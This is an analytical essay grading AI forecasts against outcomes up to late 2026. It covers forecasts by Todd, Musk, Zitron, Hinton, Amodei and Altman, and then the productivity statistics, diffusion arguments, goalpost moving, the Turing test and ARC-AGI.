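In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes a newsletter about advanced AI, compares several groups' predictions over the eighteen months to October 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

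Some of his evidence concerns forecasts for the end of 2026 that events had overtaken well before then:

| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
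| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue rate | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd includes his own mistakes and explains them. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often made predictions between the faster and slower trends, but the faster trend continued.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand researchers who had published at the main AI conferences, the median prediction for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Anyone who quoted that survey in 2025 was using the best available evidence of expert opinion, and was wrong by nearly thirty years. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted it,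 and Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

Forecasters have been slow to adjust even recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was an hour and a half. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public for the end of the year were all between three and three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and according to Todd, AI reached three hours that April.

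Todd's rule about company leaders works for a period when AI progress was speeding up, in fields where computers can check the answers. It fails badly elsewhere. Musk's 2019 promise of a million self-driving Teslas, for example, doesn't fit the rule under any reasonable reading of "a year".

Musk's forecasts about AI in general have a similar history. Marcus (2026) compares two of them in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "around the end of next year", meaning 2025. On 31 August 2026, he said that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The claims aren't identical, but his deadline was 20 months away the first time and still 16 months away when he made the second forecast 28 months later.

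In 2024 Musk based his guess about when AI would be smarter than a person mostly on the amount of AI hardware coming online, which he thought was growing tenfold about every nine months. The inference was weak because nobody knew how much hardware such an AI would need, and the deadline passed without one. Marcus is right to complain that journalists usually report a new date without mentioning the old one.

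### Have the sceptics been wrong every time?

Sceptics were right to doubt Simon's and Minsky's predictions and the promise of robotaxis by 2020. But optimists can fairly say that some well-known sceptics have predicted very badly since 2022.

The programmer Dan Luu says the AI sceptic he sees cited most is Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked the forecasts that had come due and found them generally wrong. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft, and all three grew even faster in the first half of 2026. Google had forecast 500 million users for its Gemini app by the end of 2025. Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone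 at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million. He also argued in 2024 that models' abilities had peaked, because they would keep making things up as often as they did then.

Zitron's certainty makes his record worse. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. Someone who is 99.9% sure scores almost zero when right and 0.998 when wrong, so one such failure adds about as much penalty as four 50% forecasts. Zitron didn't state probabilities, but he expressed very little doubt.

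Luu chose the predictions with some care. A hostile list on Reddit counted OpenAI's collapse within one to two years as a failed prediction by Zitron. Luu points out that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which it did. Luu left that forecast out because a company that loses money nearly always does one or the other, so being right about it shows no skill. Luu had ChatGPT compile the list of predictions, checked ChatGPT's reading against the original posts, and said that the review almost certainly contained errors.

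Luu had already reviewed the optimists in *Futurist predictions*, which took its forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. They were generally wrong too. Fans of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu found 7% on the same predictions. Luu compares Zitron, who keeps predicting no progress, with Kurzweil, who keeps predicting boundless progress, because both move the date when their forecast fails.

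Zitron's more recent predictions are harder to grade. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* notes that the failures on Luu's list run up to November 2025, and that most of Zitron's claims since then can't be tested or haven't come due. He has written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". If AI companies later run into trouble, his undated claims won't count as correct predictions.

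Zitron's failed predictions are evidence about him and anyone who borrows his reasoning, but not about other sceptics, such as Marcus on Musk's deadlines or a maintainer who rejects an AI's code.

### Why the scorecards disagree

Todd found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks public claims, had graded five of its 11 forecasts by September and found that only one had come true. The four misses were Musk's claim of 2024 and claims by Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman about radiologists, programming and office work. Both scorecards can be accurate because they measure different things.

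By its own description, the ledger logs the "loudest" public predictions, which can err in the opposite direction from typical ones. Suppose nine people guess how many years a machine will take to master some task, and their guesses are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 30. The machine takes five. The median guess was eight years, so a review of typical forecasts would find that the group expected progress to be slower than it was. But if the one-year guess made the headlines, a ledger of loud claims would record a prediction that was four years too early.

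The success rate also depends on when the predictions are checked. After three years, only the guesses of one and two years have come due. Both are wrong, so a ledger that counts only settled claims shows a success rate of zero. Two years later the machine succeeds, six of the nine guesses come true at once, and the rate rises to two-thirds. Six of the real ledger's 11 claims were still open in September, so its success rate of one in five could be quite different in a few years.

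Todd's choice of questions has the opposite bias, making forecasters look too cautious. Most of his questions concern test scores and revenue over eighteen months in which progress was fast. A test makes a good forecasting question only while models still do badly on it, and companies then train their models to do better. Questions about self-driving cars between 2015 and 2020 would have shown that nearly everyone expected progress to be faster than it was. Todd does report that he and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now.

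Opposing sides can even cite the same event. The ledger's one hit is the 2025 Olympiad gold medal, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He hadn't said it would happen, but he had put the chance at 16% or more, while the researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with him, had put it at 8%. Superforecasters in the tournament gave it 2.3%. The archive of failed predictions also lists Yudkowsky, for guessing in 2001 that AI would start improving itself out of control by about 2010.

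That archive admits only predictions that have failed or are still open, so readers can use it to check what people said but not to estimate how often they are wrong. The choice of grades can also distort a track record. Daniel Miessler's *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* first used ten categories, seven of which were varieties of being right. It switched to five after readers noticed this.

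A forecast's grade can also depend on the month in which it is graded. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checked a widely read set of 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In June 2026 it judged AI revenue to be well behind his rough projection of about $100 billion a year. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at that rate in July.

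The fairest design is to publish a fixed number of testable forecasts at regular intervals and then grade all of them. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has done this since 2018, making about ten predictions a year in recent editions and never editing their wording afterwards. Of 69 graded forecasts, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The report grades its own forecasts but publishes a reason for each verdict.

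Most of the failed predictions were wrong about timing. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China, and marked the prediction wrong a year later. By 2022 chips were at the centre of America's export controls. In an analysis of the forecasts up to 2024 that counted partial successes as half, the report scored highest on what companies would build and sell (75%) and lowest on investment and geopolitics (38%).

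Even here, the percentage means little by itself. Someone who predicts every year that no large AI company will go bankrupt could score close to 100%. The State of AI Report deliberately predicts unlikely events, so a 48% record on those may show more skill.

### How far a record should count

The most accurate forecasts were modest ones about quantities with a history, such as a test score one year ahead, especially when they were the median of many guesses. Company leaders were good at predicting how soon their own models would improve, but bad at predicting when those models would surpass people at everything or when self-driving cars would be everywhere. Superforecasters and academic researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress, especially in mathematics. People who announced that general intelligence was a year or two away, or that progress had stopped, have the worst records.

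A forecasting record can be used to decide roughly how much weight to give each group. In the tournament, the experts gave the Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Somebody who had trusted both groups equally on AI should, after the gold was won, favour the experts by the ratio of those figures, about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI questions gives about 65 to 1, but that is too strong because the questions were so closely related. The right figure is probably much closer to 4 than to 65. It also applies only to short-term questions about AI, since the groups did equally well over all 38 questions.

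The tournament's results so far are even weaker evidence about the long run, because people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

People also learn from their mistakes, which makes their old records less informative. The superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did in 2022, but in the spring of 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Nor does a good record guarantee that later forecasts will be accurate. Cotra came third of 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but a few weeks after it ended she made the forecast of METR's time horizon that she had to abandon by March.

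A forecaster's record is most useful to readers who can't examine the reasoning behind a forecast. When the reasoning is available, it matters more than the record. Musk predicts that AI will be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, but given how his earlier deadlines turned out, his word is very weak evidence. Assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down, Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They are forecasting nearly the same thing by the same date, but they have published their model and have a history of grading their own forecasts. Musk's record is no reason to reject their forecast, and a critic would have to find a fault in their model.

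## Arguments from effects on work and the economy

Three of the four failed forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger were about people's work. Optimists who make such forecasts usually argue that AI can do a certain task, so the job built around that task will be gone by a certain date. Sceptics reply that if AI were that good, its effects would show in the economic statistics.

The optimist overlooks that a job is more than any one of its tasks. If AI instantly does the work that takes up a share s of someone's time, that person can finish 1/(1 − s) times as much, which means doing the work of two people if AI does half the job and ten if it does 90%. This assumes that nobody has to check the AI's work. Even then, the employer needs fewer people only if demand for the product grows by less than output per person, and demand often grows when the price falls.

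The sceptic leaves out diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, which can take decades after the invention first works. The sceptic also assumes that national statistics are precise enough to pick up a large change in a few occupations.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In autumn 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. The ten-year period ended in autumn 2026.

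The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that neither of the two famous AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. He also recalls that the argument seemed compelling, since neural networks had recently become very good at recognising images. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the two deserve different verdicts.

The prediction that machines would get good at reading scans was right about the direction of progress. Knowable Magazine describes AI that matches or exceeds human physicians. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most look for a few particular problems in one kind of image, so a hospital can't buy one that reads everything a radiologist reads. In a survey of European Society of Radiology members published in 2024, 48% said they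 used AI, up from 20% in 2018, though AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, and that the American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by 26% in 30 years. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US government projects 5% growth in radiology jobs between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. A new doctor in America needs about five more years to qualify as a radiologist, so if hospitals had followed the advice, they would have run short in the early 2020s.

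Hinton had evidence about images but none about hospitals, where radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, take biopsies and are legally responsible for the diagnosis. If reading scans took 40% of their time and AI did all of it, the same staff could handle about 1.7 times as many patients (1/0.6), and hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than about 67%. Radiologists told CNN that doctors' use of imaging and an ageing population are probably pushing demand up. The Decoder reports that Hinton now says he was right about the general direction, but that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" instead of replacing them.

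Sceptics have since cited radiologists as proof that AI won't replace workers, but one well-paid, heavily regulated profession with growing demand is a poor guide to the others. Telephone operators, by contrast, spent most of their time on one task, connecting calls, and automatic switches eliminated nearly all of their jobs. But AT&T began installing the switches around 1920 and finished in 1978, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the loss of these jobs could still have been wrong about the date by half a century.

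### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reproduces the remarks. Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted built, at least for a time, but most retellings omit this qualification.

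The six months ended in September 2025. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that businesses were using more AI-written code but were nowhere near 90%. Amodei then said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this narrower version of the forecast and concluded that it probably wasn't true either.

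Within months the claim looked much better. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, had set a calendar reminder to laugh at the forecast after a year. When March 2026 came, he thought it might well be true that AI generated at least 90% of new lines of code.

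Gruber had no count, and there is no agreed way to measure AI's share of code. In February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub (batches of saved changes on the main site for sharing code) at about 4%. That figure leaves out code written by other companies' tools and code that programmers copied from a chatbot and saved under their own names. Counting lines of code can instead overstate how much work AI has replaced. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day but now also has AI produce 900 lines of extra tests and throwaway scripts, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced none of the programmer's work.

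Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures that come closer to what people want to know, including how much AI research and development AI performs. The company counts Claude as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. By that measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). People still led about three-quarters of the work, even though the company's best-known programmers no longer type code. The measure weights tasks by the human time they take, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

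Amodei correctly predicted that AI would write a growing share of code, but he expected it to happen too soon. AI did not reach 90% within three to six months even at his own company, and nobody has measured whether it now writes 90% of the world's code. He could see how fast AI was spreading among Anthropic's engineers, but people who build a tool are a poor sample for predicting how quickly everyone else will adopt it.

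### Agents in the workforce

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The words "may" and "first" make this claim hard to refute, since one useful agent at one company would nearly satisfy it. In October Andrej Karpathy responded that this would be the decade of agents, not the year.

By Willison's account, the models that made coding agents dependable came out in November, about six weeks before Altman's deadline. Adoption came later still. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its own agent, Codex. Among active users of ChatGPT and Codex at organisations other than OpenAI, the share using Codex rose from just over 0% in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026. In a sample of individual Codex users, about a quarter had given it at least one job that an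 AI model estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

If "workforce" means programmers, Altman's date was off by months. For other office jobs, the forecast is still open. He had evidence that agents were improving but little evidence that they were reliable enough for daily work, so his inference was weak.

### Are people who use AI faster?

People's own reports of whether AI helps them are unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

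The trial was sound evidence that the tools of early 2025 didn't speed up those developers. They knew their projects intimately, so they had the least to gain from a tool without that knowledge. Sceptics who cited the trial as proof that AI doesn't help programmers were assuming that the result would also hold for beginners, unfamiliar code and later models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who came back from the first trial and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented the 18% figure as proof of a boost, because METR said the data were too compromised to measure the effect.

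Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the trial. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Withholding such tasks lowers the measured time savings. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to 2 hours but doesn't help with the others. AI then saves 45% of the time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the trial would measure a saving of only 15%.

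METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. The reluctance is weaker evidence, since the first trial's developers were also convinced that AI was helping. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People also thought they worked about three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. The gap between speed and value makes sense if people use AI for extra jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

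OpenAI has a different kind of evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them, with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

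Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the success rate even if the agents did not improve. Suppose agents consistently succeed at 80% of easy jobs and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy jobs rises from a fifth to a half, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 45%, almost exactly the improvement in the first row. The figures could also understate the improvement, because people tend to hand over harder work once they trust an agent. OpenAI has no comparison group, so nobody can tell from its figures how much faster its research goes.

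The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents. But in interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", The Rundown AI reports. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and said Codex had helped produce important ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The 95% of pilots that failed

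In 2025, sceptics often cited a statistic from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by the NANDA project at MIT's Media Lab. The report stated that companies had put $30 billion to $40 billion into generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting no return. As the figure spread, people restated it as "95% of AI pilots fail".

BigDATAwire points out that the report gives little explanation of how it calculated its failure rate. The report counted a pilot as a failure unless it produced sustained gains in profit, so a tool that saved staff an hour a day without raising profit would have failed. A critic quoted in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* also notes the small sample of 52 organisations and 153 survey respondents. BigDATAwire adds that the project has ties to companies developing AI agents, which gave it an interest in showing that existing products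 disappoint.

The popular version also used the wrong denominator. In the study, 60% of organisations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use, so one in four of those that ran a pilot went on to regular use. Nobody can say whether that rate is bad without a comparable figure for ordinary software projects, which also fail often.

*The GenAI Divide* had stronger evidence for its claim that few companies could point to a profit from AI in the first half of 2025. The technology may not have worked well enough, or companies may not yet have learned to use it. The paper favoured the second explanation, and found that tools bought from outside reached regular use about twice as often as tools that companies built themselves. Most people who quoted its 95% failure figure used it to argue that the technology didn't work well enough.

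### What the productivity figures can show

Labour productivity is the value of what an economy produces divided by the hours people work. If AI lets people do more in less time, productivity should rise eventually. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, covers American businesses outside farming up to the third quarter of 2026:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, yearly rate |
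|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

Optimists can point to the last row, where output grew at a rate of 4.9% while hours didn't change, as would happen if machines were doing more of the work. But the second quarter's rate was only 1.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%. The revision of 1.3 percentage points was more than half the long-run yearly rate of 2.2%. Productivity last rose this fast in the third quarter of 2020, because of the pandemic. Growth has also been faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but that period began three years before ChatGPT was released.

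The yearly figure is steadier, and at 2.4% it is barely above the average since 1947. A sceptic can fairly use it against very large claims. If AI had taken over a tenth of the country's work in the past year, output per hour would have risen by about 11%, whether the workers it replaced had stopped working or moved to equally productive jobs. The actual rise was much smaller, so AI hasn't replaced nearly that much labour.

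The same figure can't rule out smaller claims. Suppose that programmers earn 2% of the country's wages and that AI has made them 50% more productive over two years. That would change their working lives enormously, but it would add only about 1% to national output, or half a percentage point a year, which is less than ordinary swings in productivity. So "we would see it in the statistics" is a sound argument against claims of mass replacement of workers, but a weak one against claims that AI is very useful to some of them.

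The classic version of this argument is the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He was right about the statistics at the time, but American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and economists credit computers with much of the improvement.

### Electricity and the factory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, explain such delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process of organisations learning to use those products. They argue that AI models can improve very quickly, while their effect on the economy grows only as fast as people, companies and laws change.

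Their main example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories saw large gains in productivity only in the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to every machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but had little other benefit. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings, new training and managers who thought about production differently, and few owners wanted to scrap a working factory.

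By this analogy, a company that gives its staff a chatbot but changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into the number of people who use AI. One survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but suggested that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

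The obvious objection to comparing AI with electricity is that companies don't need new buildings to use AI. They already have computers and internet connections, so a better model reaches all of its customers on the day it is released. An AI agent may also be able to help reorganise an office around itself, which a dynamo couldn't do for a factory, or fit into the office as it is, as a new employee would. Codex rose from almost nothing to 17% of users in ten months, far faster than anything in the history of electricity.

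That objection holds up well for software. It is weaker where the delay comes from people who must answer for mistakes, such as doctors, judges and airline regulators, because a faster model doesn't shorten a clinical trial or change who gets sued. That 17% also makes no distinction between using an agent once and rebuilding a department around it. Nobody yet knows whether AI will take five years or thirty to spread, and the analogy can't settle the question because it rests on the history of only one technology.

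"Diffusion takes time" also has the same flaw as "the next model will fix it". It can excuse any disappointing figure, and so it is worth something only with a date attached or a place where the excuse doesn't apply. Such places exist. OpenAI offers its own staff as an example of how people use agents when cost, access and training are no obstacle. Its researchers run agents for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per person per day, according to The Rundown AI. Work of that kind can be waste, but there is other evidence from the same company. Epoch AI looked at the changes that engineers made to the public code of Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one person produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. (AI models estimated those hours too.)

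If slow adoption is holding other companies back, software firms that work much as OpenAI does should reach similar results within a few years, even with 2026 models. If they adopt the same tools, reorganise around them and still gain little, the sceptics will have been right to blame the tools rather than the customers. Answering the question from national productivity figures would take far longer.

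## Changing the definition of success

People often stop accepting a test they agreed on in advance once they see the result, so the test doesn't settle their dispute. Goalpost moving means changing the standard for success after someone has met or missed it. Sceptics do it when they raise a standard that a machine has just met, and optimists do it when they lower one so that a promise counts as kept.

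People have raised the bar for machine intelligence so often that the pattern has a name, the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that once a machine could solve a problem, people stopped treating the ability to solve it as evidence of intelligence. Chess is the usual example. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, people had used chess as a stand-in for thinking, but cared much less about it after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real" intelligence each time a machine meets the definition, to keep humans special.

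Douglas Hofstadter's guess about chess shows why changing the definition of success can be justified. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, because a program that good would need general intelligence. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, and it could do nothing but play chess. Since hardly anyone thought Deep Blue was generally intelligent, the reasonable conclusion was that chess was a bad test of general intelligence.

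Examples of lowering the bar are just as easy to find, though the move has no famous name. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing a third of the judges that it was human. Turing had never set such a pass mark. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) points out that the organisers had turned his forecast for the year 2000 into a standard. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges could excuse its bad answers.

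Company leaders have also changed the definition of success. Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code, then after the deadline narrowed the claim to Anthropic and some companies it worked with. In December 2024 Sam Altman said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would matter much less. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most paid work, and it is hard to see how such systems could matter little. Either he expected AGI to spread very slowly or he had a less demanding definition in mind.

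### When a change is fair

Accusing someone of "moving the goalposts" is itself a rhetorical move, popular partly because it lets the accuser skip the question of whether the new objection is true. The accuser assumes that one person held the old standard and has now dropped it, but has often conflated two people, such as one who said in 1990 that chess needed real thought and another who never believed it. The accuser also assumes that the old standard was a good one. Even someone who changes the standard purely out of embarrassment may have found a real flaw in the old one.

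People can also learn what they meant by a standard when a machine nearly meets it. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 describes a seminar about AI companions. The class was asking whether a text-only friendship with an AI could be real, since people have text-only friendships with each other. A student with such friends realised they had always assumed they would meet if one of them travelled near the other, which nobody had needed to say before there were companions who couldn't meet in person.

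Four questions help to tell a fair revision from an evasion:

- Did the critic announce the change before the result?
- Does the critic say what the old test failed to measure?
- Could a machine pass the new test?
- Would people have to pass it too?

When the bar has been lowered, the third question becomes whether anything could fail to clear it. A change can still be justified if the answer to one question is "no." People dropped chess as a test after the result, but they could say exactly what it had missed. A change made after the result needs better answers to the other three questions, because the critic had a motive to find a fault.

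The blogger offers a related test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they used Newton's theory to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Believers in an Earth-centred universe had kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits, which fitted the old observations but predicted nothing new. By analogy, a sceptic who responds to a machine's success with a new test and a forecast about it is doing better than one who only explains why the success doesn't count.

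### The Turing test

Turing's own standard compared how often a man and a machine could fool a questioner. In his game, a man tries to convince the questioner that he is a woman, while a woman tries to help the questioner. Turing asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part and a person took the woman's.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the simpler standard of whether questioners could identify the person more often than by guessing. In each of 1,023 games, a questioner exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used internet slang, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules,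 23% of the time. If they had been guessing, they would have picked it about half the time.

When a machine passed the Turing test in a 2025 study, the news drew little attention. Many commentators said that the test had never measured intelligence. This looks like the AI effect, but philosophers had been saying since the 1960s that the test might be too easy because human judges are easy to fool. People who relied on the test until 2025 and then dropped it should explain what it missed. One decent explanation is that questioners in the study made small talk in 61% of games. They did best when they wrote something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried.

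It is fairer to object to the character Goostman played than to the one GPT-4.5 played. Many of the people GPT-4.5 competed with were undergraduates, so a slangy young person was an ordinary contestant, and Turing expected the machine to pretend. He even suggested that it make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. That proved to be good advice, since questioners made some of their most accurate verdicts by noticing that a witness didn't know something any AI should know.

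Temtsin and colleagues objected to the time limit because Turing never set one and people in a hurry may ask shallower questions. In their 37 games with no limit, only one questioner took the machine for the person. They also ran Turing's game with a man and a woman as a benchmark. Dropping the limit does well on all four questions: the rules date from 1950, the paper explains what a short game misses, a good enough machine could pass, and people play the same game for comparison.

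Their conclusion that claims of a pass are "premature" is weaker, because they tested GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, and can't show what a newer one would do. The paper also reports that in Jones and Bergen's later test, with 15-minute games, GPT-5 played a character and questioners identified it correctly only 41% of the time. That is still a pass by the guessing standard, though by a smaller margin than GPT-4.5's in five-minute games, and the change of model may explain the difference.

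Whether an AI model passes also depends on who is questioning it. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, although little of the text that models learn from is in Finnish. In another test, with rock climbers, a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about how climbing feels physically. It is still an open question, as it was in 1950, whether passing with every kind of questioner would show that a machine thinks.

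### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently someone picks up new skills, so he wanted puzzles that nobody could have practised. The best programs at the time scored around 5%. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

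OpenAI's o3 scored about 80% on the ARC benchmark in late 2024. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released a harder version in 2025 and a third in March 2026. The third version is made of small games with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. When gus1365199 wrote about it that spring, the best models scored under half a per cent.

Models then improved quickly. In July, OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's setup handicapped its model by throwing away its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game when it could keep that reasoning, while no leading model had passed the first level in the official setup. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's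 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores that the foundation published on 4 December. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

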